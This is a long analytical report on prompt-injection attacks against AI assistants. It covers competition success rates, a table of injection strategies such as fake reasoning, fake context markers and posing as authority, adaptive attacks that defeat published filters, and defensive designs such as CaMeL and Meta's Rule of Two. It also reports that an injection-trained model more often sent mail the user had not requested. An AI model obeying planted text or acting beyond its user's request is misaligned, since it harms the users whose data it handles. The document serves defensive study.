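Meta had earlier found flaws in the barrier that stopped NebuSec. Muse's virtual machines run on KVM, a part of Linux that lets one physical server act as many computers. An escape from KVM would let someone in one virtual machine reach the server beneath it or other users' machines. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several flaws of this kind in the weeks before the release. At least one was related to a 16-year-old KVM flaw reported in July.

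According to Koebler's source at Meta and internal documents, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. This would have been more serious than NebuSec's chain, which affected only people whose copy of Muse opened the malicious page. An attacker trying to escape from KVM does not need a victim to open anything, because every Muse account comes with a virtual machine on Meta's servers and the attacker can work from their own. Cloud companies have long rented virtual machines to strangers and had to defend against such escapes. For Meta, its executives wrote in an internal post, running agents for users was "a fundamentally different paradigm".

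The post says the security work began on 27 August, 12 days before launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after people began connecting their accounts. Koebler's source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. That prediction comes from one anonymous person, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. But the executives' post independently confirms "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes".

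A KVM escape combined with NebuSec's chain could in principle take an attacker from one web page to many users' credentials, though nobody has shown the two working together. Meta's engineers fixed the individual flaws, reduced what the assistants could reach, and limited which network addresses their host servers could contact. The last two changes would also reduce the damage from an undiscovered escape.

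## How often attacks succeed, and what the rates mean at platform scale

A video of a successful attack on an assistant proves that the attack can work, but doesn't show how many attempts it took. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted. These rates depend heavily on the test. Published rates for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, range from 0.5% to 63%. The 0.5% figure comes from a large public competition with strict rules about what counted as a success.

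### The 2026 competition

Earlier tests tended to become outdated quickly. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, measured whether text planted in tool results could misdirect an assistant, but not whether the user would notice. It is not regularly updated, while attackers and developers keep changing their methods.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

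There were 41 scenarios: 18 with tools such as mail or shopping, 15 with programming assistants, and 8 where the model operated a computer through its screen. The final results leave out four scenarios from a pilot round. In each scenario, the user made an innocent request, and the attacker could write one piece of the material the assistant would read. For example, a user asks which emails are urgent. The attacker writes one marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

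In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Ordinary code checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the assistant's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it kept the attack hidden from the user, with a pass mark of 7. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The rates for Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%, and the rate for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 4.8%. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. Tool scenarios, which most resemble a consumer assistant with a connected mailbox, had the highest overall rate at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for programming.

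These rates count only attacks that the assistant's reply also concealed, which lowers them considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed the action only about 24% of the time, which implies it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. A user who notices that an email was wrongly marked as read can undo it, but noticing helps much less after the assistant has forwarded a password to a stranger. For harms like that, the higher rate, which counts every harmful action whether or not it was concealed, is the better measure.

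Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. But the rates are averages that include many clumsy attempts, and a real attacker might be content with an attack the user notices too late. A skilled attacker could therefore succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

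### Which attacks worked, and on which models

The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. Some of the results were:

| Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Inserting invented reasoning that looks like the model's own | 4.3% |
| Telling the model not to think critically | 4.1% |
| Promising rewards or threatening punishment | 4.0% |
| Faking the markers that separate parts of the context | 4.0% |
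| Posing as the user or someone in authority | 3.4% |
| Claiming an emergency | 3.3% |
| Switching to another language | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotion | 1.6% |

All but three of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, whereas success rates for different models varied by a factor of 17. Most attempts mixed several strategies, so the true differences between strategies may be larger. Even so, a filter that recognises one popular strategy would leave an attacker plenty of others.

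Some attacks needed almost no adjustment for a new target. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect what a few dozen persistent people could do.

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others. Of these, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

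An attacker who practises on a weak model that anyone can download will learn little about beating a strong one. But attackers can usually open an account with the product they want to attack and practise there, though the vendor may notice.

More capable models were not reliably harder to mislead. The researchers compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. That would mean capability explains about a tenth of the variation, but with so few models, a correlation this size could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones did resist better. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

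Of the attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the rerun, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this difference comes from how the attacks were selected, since 344 of them were chosen because they worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none because they worked against Gemini 3 Pro.

### One model, many rates

Two other tests of Opus 4.5 gave quite different figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. Anthropic's own test covered browser use and gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

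| What the testers measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Competition: harmful action taken and hidden, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Competition: harmful action taken, hidden or not, per attempt | about 2% |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Competition: scenarios beaten at least once | 35% |
| Strong attacks, 1 try | 4.7% |
| Strong attacks, 10 tries | 33.6% |
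| Strong attacks, 100 tries | 63% |
| Browser attacks, model alone | 8.0% |
| Browser attacks, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The last two rows show how much the software around a model can reduce the success of attacks. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the success rate by a factor of five to seven for all four models tested. Without those safeguards, the rate varied by less than a factor of two across the models, from 8.0% to 13.8%.

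Success rates also depend on the tools an assistant uses. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6% within 200 tries. Safeguards lowered the 200-try rate to 57.1%. A company could accurately quote only the first result, but most consumers don't use that product.

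### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At the competition's lowest attack success rate, 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The chance passes 50% at 139 attempts.

Attempts are not independent. If they were, a 4.7% chance per try would mean that 38% of attackers succeed against Opus 4.5 within ten tries and 99% within a hundred. The benchmark rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some targets are much harder than others. A hundred failures against a hard target suggest that the next attempt will fail too.

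A simple model fits those figures. Suppose that each try has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate for a single try is then 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7%, and for ten tries the model predicts 34%, almost exactly what the testers measured. Other mixes of vulnerable and resistant targets would fit as well, and a better attacker might succeed against the remaining 37%.

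The competition shows the same clustering. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 per scenario. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, each with a 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have beaten about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat 13. (Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference.) The formula therefore tends to overstate what persistence achieves against one well-defended target, and is more useful for showing that a low rate per attempt does not necessarily mean a low risk.

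### Ten million mailboxes

Suppose ten million users each have an assistant that reads a planted text once. At a success rate of 0.5%, the expected number of successful attacks is 10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000. Even at 0.01%, it is 1,000.

The average of 50,000 holds whether or not the exposures are independent, but the likely range around it depends on independence. If the exposures were independent, the total would nearly always fall within about 450 of 50,000. Suppose instead that an attacker sends everyone the same text, and that one text in 200 works on every assistant while the others work on none. The average is still 50,000, but 199 out of 200 such campaigns would have no victims and the other would have ten million. Real campaigns would fall between these extremes, because the exposures share the same text and model but involve different mailboxes.

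Attackers can also test several hundred versions of a text on their own account and send out only the one that worked. In the rerun, attacks that had once succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against the same model again at least half the time. That rate would not carry over to a mass mailing, because participants wrote for one conversation they could see, while a mass email has to work in millions of different inboxes. But the success rate of a mass mailing could still be far above 0.5%. If the copies are identical, the platform can stop them all with one block, so how quickly it notices a campaign may matter as much as the campaign's average success rate.

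### The newest figures from the developers

Anthropic's recent models resist prompt injection much better than Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 in every injection test.

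Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, its most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark. But its injection tests covered the product as users meet it, in which a safety classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that all the successful attacks ran on that older model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can therefore move a conversation to a model that is easier to mislead.

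OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's October figures as 97.13% for indirect injection, which implies that 2.87% of those attacks succeeded, and 99.99% for direct injection. The competition's rerun and the strong-attack benchmark both tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same period as Opus 4.5, so their results are a poor guide to how Google's assistant compares with the others now.

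The rates for GPT-6 Sol (2.87%) and Opus 5 (2.0%) can't be used to rank the two models, because the tests used different attacks and scenarios, and the Opus 5 figure allows 15 attempts. Anthropic's own figures can't always be compared with one another either, because some describe a model alone and others a model with its safeguards. A fair comparison would test every company's finished product on the same tasks with the same tools, and give equally skilled attackers the same number of attempts.

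Even when every attack in a test fails, the true success rate could be high enough to matter at this scale. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 2.3% for 129 scenarios and 0.4% for the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code in July. A rate of 0.4% would mean about 40,000 successes in ten million exposures. The true rate may be far lower, but lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, and those attempts would have to resemble what attackers will actually try.

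### What is known about real victims

There is much less evidence of attacks on real consumers. The best-documented victims are the Instagram owners whose accounts attackers took over through Meta's support assistant, though that barely counts as prompt injection. Microsoft found businesses using indirect injection on real people by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, but this finding does not show how many assistants followed the instructions. The attacks using calendar invitations, Copilot links and the malicious page that compromised Muse were all demonstrations by researchers.

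Writers on the subject sometimes blur the distinction between attacks that could happen and attacks that have happened. Chu introduces three "production incidents", but describes each as something an attacker can do and names no victim. The survey cites an espionage campaign run with AI and a flaw in a Claude browser extension as confirmation that attackers are exploiting assistants. But the spies used AI as their own tool rather than misdirecting someone else's assistant, and the existence of a flaw doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. Cross relays an IBM estimate that prompt-injection breaches cost an average of $5.89 million each. This suggests that some companies have suffered such breaches, but an average doesn't show how many there were or whether any consumers lost money.

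The lack of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. Suppose there was a 50% chance that criminals ran a certain kind of campaign last year. If such a campaign would become public 95% of the time, as a wave of stolen accounts might, hearing nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would become public only 10% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the probability only to 47%. Quiet copying of emails probably belongs in the second group, because the competition showed that a misled assistant will often write a reply that doesn't reveal the attack, and a victim whose password is later found to be stolen is likely to blame an ordinary phishing email.

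Attacks through an assistant's memory are especially hard to count. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests an attack that carries over from one session to another. Individual studies have tested such attacks, and one, MINJA, got its text into an assistant's memory 98.2% of the time. A user harmed this way would also have little reason to connect the harm with an email they received weeks earlier and had since forgotten.

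## Designs that limit what a misled assistant can do

Developers can make an assistant harder to mislead, and they can limit the harm a misled assistant can do. If planted text works with probability *p* and causes the user an average loss of *L* when it does, the expected loss per attempt is *pL*. Training the assistant and marking or filtering untrusted text lower *p*. Narrow permissions, checks in code and confirmation prompts lower *L*. An attacker can raise *p* again by rewording the planted text, but rewording does not change what an access token permits.

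### Making the model harder to mislead

Several developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the company's standing instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in an email or web page. The model learns this ranking from examples, so it tends to follow it but may not always do so. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Known attacks still scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it, on a scale where 1 means the attack always works. Newer models resist such attacks much better.

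A developer who can't retrain the model can change how outside text appears in its context. Spotlighting puts markers around that text or encodes it, to make its origin clearer to the model. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text.

Filters check tool results before they reach the model. Most are classifiers, small models trained on harmless text and known injections, which block anything that scores too high. Others delete the suspicious part and pass on the rest.

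Stricter filters also block more harmless mail, and nearly all mail is harmless. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 99% of injections but flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of ten million emails, it would catch 99 of the 100 injections and flag about 100,000 harmless emails, or roughly a thousand false alarms for each injection caught.

### Attacks designed against the defence

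Developers usually tested these defences on fixed lists of known attacks, and most reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks.

In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. One version used the model's internals to calculate which changes would help. Another trained a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they worked. A third kept the best texts so far and had a language model produce variations of them. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

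Two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks. The results for the ten that target prompt injection were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
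| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case.

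These rates are much higher than the 0.5% to 8.5% in the Gray Swan competition, partly because the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, whereas Nasr and colleagues let a search improve each attack first. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a commercial product would probably hide. A real attacker would often do worse. Even so, a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of safety against an attacker who can keep refining theirs. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

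### Newer filters and a training failure

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, January 2026) proposes giving the assistant only the data it needs. Before a tool runs, the model generates a description of the data the tool should return, including its format and limits. A separate call to the model then extracts only that data from the result. If the assistant needs a date, it receives only the date, without any instructions in the surrounding text.

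This works badly when the assistant needs a whole email, for example to summarise it. For such cases, Yu and colleagues added a trial run in which the software shows the text to the model and checks for a tool call. If one occurs, the software can reject the text or have the model remove the part that caused the call.

The two steps together kept attack success below 1% on AgentDojo, but only against three fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker beat MELON, which also relies on a trial run, with text that had a different effect during the trial. The same kind of attack might work against these two steps. Parsing also can't catch a wrong answer in the right format, so an attacker's email address passes as easily as a colleague's.

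*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who saw only whether an attack had worked and had six rounds to improve it. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Attackers' success rate against DataFilter, which removes suspicious passages, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On every model, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also reduced the share of harmless tasks the assistant completed by a quarter to a half.

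Adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request spelled out the action and its details, and 54.2% of the time when the request left the action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". An attacker can add an item to a to-do list without writing anything that looks like an injection.

Training against injections can make an assistant more likely to do things the user did not ask for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injected commands. The user had asked only for a summary, and the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model sent a reply 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. On similar emails without that claim, the rates were 49.8% and 85.1%. The researchers suggest that the training taught the model to resist text that looks like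 an attack, but not to stay within the user's request.

### Limits enforced outside the model

The simplest way to reduce the damage is to give the assistant less access. The Frontier Model Forum describes permissions that last for a single task and a "logged out" mode in which an assistant browses without the user's credentials. A misled assistant in that mode can't buy anything through the user's shopping account. The Forum notes that temporary permissions work poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

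OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions are authorised, so developers can also check each action, as Muse's Sentinel does with outgoing requests. For example, a rule might let the mail tool send email only to people in the user's contacts.

Progent, a research system, checks every tool call against such rules. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, on which Progent lowered the rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They call this a single small test. With their stronger search, Ma and colleagues reached 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, which is still far below the rates against most filters. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed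 by at most seven percentage points.

In Progent, a language model writes the rules and can update them during a task, which gives an attacker another model to mislead. Having a person write the rules in advance avoids this problem, but that person can't anticipate every reasonable request.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to decide when an assistant may act alone. It names three properties:

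- **A:** the assistant processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" says that an assistant should have at most two of these three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and making changes or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the assistant's actions, or the developer must provide "another reliable means of validation".

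The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, which inspired it, but property C also covers changes such as deleting files, so the rule applies to more than data theft. Meta applies it to the same mail-forwarding attack that the Frontier Model Forum describes:

| Properties kept | What the mail assistant gives up |
|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders. |
| A and C | It has no real private data, for example because it runs in a test environment. |
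| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. |

An assistant's properties can also change partway through a session. For example, it might research a trip on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the user's private files.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. A trusted sender's account may have been stolen, and a mail assistant that can't read messages from strangers would miss much of what people want help with. Meta's support assistant had all three properties less than five months after the rule appeared, and it lacked the address check that should have provided the validation. For the personal assistants now on sale, following the rule usually means asking the user.

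### Users who approve without reading

A confirmation prompt helps only if it accurately shows what the software is about to do. The prompt should take the recipient and attachments directly from the tool request, because a misled model could describe them falsely. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini worked by getting the user to say yes to a different question.

The user also has to read the prompt. Suppose someone sees 30 approval requests a day, and one request a year is malicious. Approving everything without looking would be a mistake only about once in 11,000 requests, so their experience would give them little reason to slow down.

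Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even careful people lapse, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" when people click through them. Neither source measures how often users of AI assistants approve malicious requests, so it is hard to say how much protection the prompts give.

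Asking users to approve fewer actions would help if the software can identify which actions are safe to take without approval. To identify them, it must track where the data in each action came from.

### CaMeL, step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. It never sees outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a name, such as "email summary 1", so it can have the software display that output without reading it.

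Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere found a gap in this design. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address there. An attacker who can edit the notes can therefore supply a different one. The privileged model then carries out the right plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

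Their 2025 system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), adds labels that follow the data. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
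3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Any value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the rules for that tool. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

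The developers call these labels capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that separating the models protects the choice of actions, while the labels protect the data used in those actions.

The rule for readers can be written with sets. Let *R*(*x*) be the people allowed to read *x*. If the assistant derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

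and it may send *z* to a group of recipients *S* only if *S* ⊆ *R*(*z*). If Anna and Ben may both read a budget but only Anna may read a certain email, then only Anna may receive a summary of the two.

### One invitation, three defences

Suppose a stranger sends a user a calendar invitation and writes instructions in its description for the assistant to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. Later the user asks the assistant, "What's on my calendar this week?"

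A filter scans the invitation before the model processes it. If the filter detects the instruction, it blocks the attack. If the attacker has reworded the text until it passes, the result depends on the model's training.

A confirmation prompt can stop a misled model just before it acts. When the model tries to use the mail tool, for example, the software first asks the user whether to forward 12 messages to an unfamiliar address. A user who only asked about their calendar has good reason to refuse, but the attack succeeds if they approve out of habit.

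With CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan without seeing the invitation:

```
events  = read_calendar("this week")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these events", events)
show_user(summary)
```

The interpreter runs only the steps in the plan, and none of them sends mail. The planted instruction reaches the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, so the instruction can at most change the summary.

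A request to send something is harder to protect. Suppose the user says, "Send the budget to the organiser of Thursday's meeting." The attacker sent the invitation for that meeting, and it contains no command, only an address that resembles a colleague's.

```
event   = find_event("Thursday")
address = quarantined_model("Find the organiser's address", event)
budget  = find_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
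```

There is nothing suspicious for a filter to detect. A confirmation prompt shows the file and the kind of recipient the user expected, so even a user who reads it may approve. CaMeL labels `address` as coming from the invitation, and the attacker is not among the people allowed to read `budget`, so the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the user about the unknown address. If it asks, CaMeL also depends on the user's attention, but its prompt can explain what is unusual about the request.

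| What the invitation does | Filter | Confirmation prompt | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant to forward mail | Stops it if it recognises the text | Stops it if the user reads the prompt | Stops it, because the plan has no step that sends mail |
| Gives a false address | Probably misses it | May fail even if the user reads the prompt | Refuses or asks, because the address came from outside |
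| Gives a false meeting time | Probably misses it | Never appears, because the assistant takes no action | Lets it through |

### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against adaptive attacks on five models. CaMeL was the most effective, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the models.

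Developers of rival systems report much larger drops in task completion with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a similar completion rate for CaMeL, 31.0%. CaMeL was also slow, taking 81.7 seconds per task in *ToolFence* (2026), compared with 6.3 seconds with no defence.

These authors have an interest in making CaMeL look bad, and setup can make a large difference. CaMeL writes the code that handles a tool's result before seeing the result, so it needs to know the result's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give that format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add it to get reasonable results. The missing format information might explain some of the low scores.

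Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in October 2026, on teams of assistants in which one delegates work to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If this trend continues, strict designs will reduce task completion less as models improve.

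GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would have brought its drawbacks with no measured gain in security. But the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result may not hold against adaptive ones. The case for CaMeL is strongest where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

Most of the failed tasks needed a step that the assistant could identify only after seeing some data. An ordinary assistant can then change its plan, but CaMeL can follow only the paths it wrote at the start. It therefore struggles with requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the actions are listed in outside text. Attacks also work best on these requests, so much of the lost usefulness comes from removing the freedom that attackers exploit.

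Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair. They accept that strict data-flow rules can cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but point out that real products require approval before an undefended assistant takes consequential actions. An assistant that tracks its data can skip the approval request when the data's labels show an action is safe. In the researchers' tests, a basic version needed up to a third fewer approvals with no loss in completed tasks.

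The Prudentia system can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. A to-do list with ten items then needs one approval instead of ten. This reduces fatigue but makes each approval riskier, because a user who approves a list without noticing the attacker's item has authorised that item too.

### Moving between assistants and screens

CaMeL's protection can fail when assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one assistant read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinator correctly kept the database text away from its own planning model but included a summary of it in a request to the third assistant. The third assistant treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. All the attacks that still succeeded in their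 larger test worked this way. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped these attacks but lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points.

Assistants that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a plan written in advance has to allow for whatever might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model include branches in the plan, such as closing a cookie notice if one is visible. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an attacker can design an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, so that the assistant clicks it and lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan.

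Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that these attacks succeeded against the screen version of CaMeL almost as often as against an ordinary assistant (87.8% and 90.5% of the time). When they limited where each branch could lead and what values it could use, no attack succeeded, and the assistant retained 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. They designed both the defence and the test, so an attack designed by someone else would be a better trial.

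### False answers that break no rule

CaMeL assumes that the request came from the user, but the Copilot links that Varonis found put an attacker's words where the user's question should be. An assistant built like CaMeL would write its plan from those words, so the separation between the two models would not help. Its rules on recipients might still stop the data from leaving.

Data can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions, as it did through Claude's choice of links. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a plan that repeats a harmless web request, with the number of repetitions depending on a secret. Anyone who can count the requests then learns the secret.

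The most common weakness of these designs is probably that the assistant can still give a wrong answer. A user who asks for a summary has authorised the assistant to show them one, and the summary may repeat whatever a stranger wrote, such as a false claim in an invitation that a meeting has moved. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the summary includes that line, the user may forward the file themselves. Meta lists misinformation in an assistant's answers among the problems the Rule of Two doesn't solve.

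Rules about where data may go cannot determine whether the data is true. The interpreter's labels could still help the user judge, because they show which parts of an answer came from outside. An assistant could show that the new meeting time came from an invitation by someone who isn't in the user's contacts, and leave the old time on the calendar until the user has checked.

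## Testing before release, and which flaws each test would find

Designs like CaMeL and Muse's virtual machine protect users only if the code that enforces them works. Muse's Sentinel, for example, misclassified some requests and let them out. Companies can test for such mistakes in several ways before release, and each tends to find different flaws.

### Listing the paths before testing them

A threat model is a written list of what attackers might want from a product, how they could try to get it, and what should stop them. A team can write one from the design alone, when mistakes are still cheap to correct. For an assistant, it should pair every source of text with every action. An assistant with six sources and five actions needs at least 30 entries, and a few entries for the products in earlier sections might look like this:

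| Source | Action | What the attacker gains | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | Send mail | Copies of private messages | The recipient must be in the user's contacts |
| Person in a support chat | Send a reset link | Someone else's account | The address must already be on the account |
| Phone notification | Start a video call | A view of the room | An approval screen that the model can't alter |
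| Stranger's email | Show an image in the reply | Data hidden in the image's address | No allowed domain fetches outside addresses |

Testers can then check whether each protection in the last column works. If a row has nothing in that column, the team has found a flaw before writing any code.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team chooses what to test. It recommends starting with the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because this is more likely to find problems that matter in practice.

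A threat model covers only the threats its writers think of, and it goes out of date when the product changes. When Gemini began reading phone notifications aloud, an existing threat model would have needed a new entry for every action Gemini could take.

### Tests of the ordinary code

In an authorisation test, a tester uses one account to try something that only the owner of another account should be able to do, and the software passes if it refuses. Two test accounts would have been enough to find the Meta AI bug that exposed people's prompts. AppSecure's *Bug Bounty Research* traces that bug to a missing ownership check on a single value in the request.

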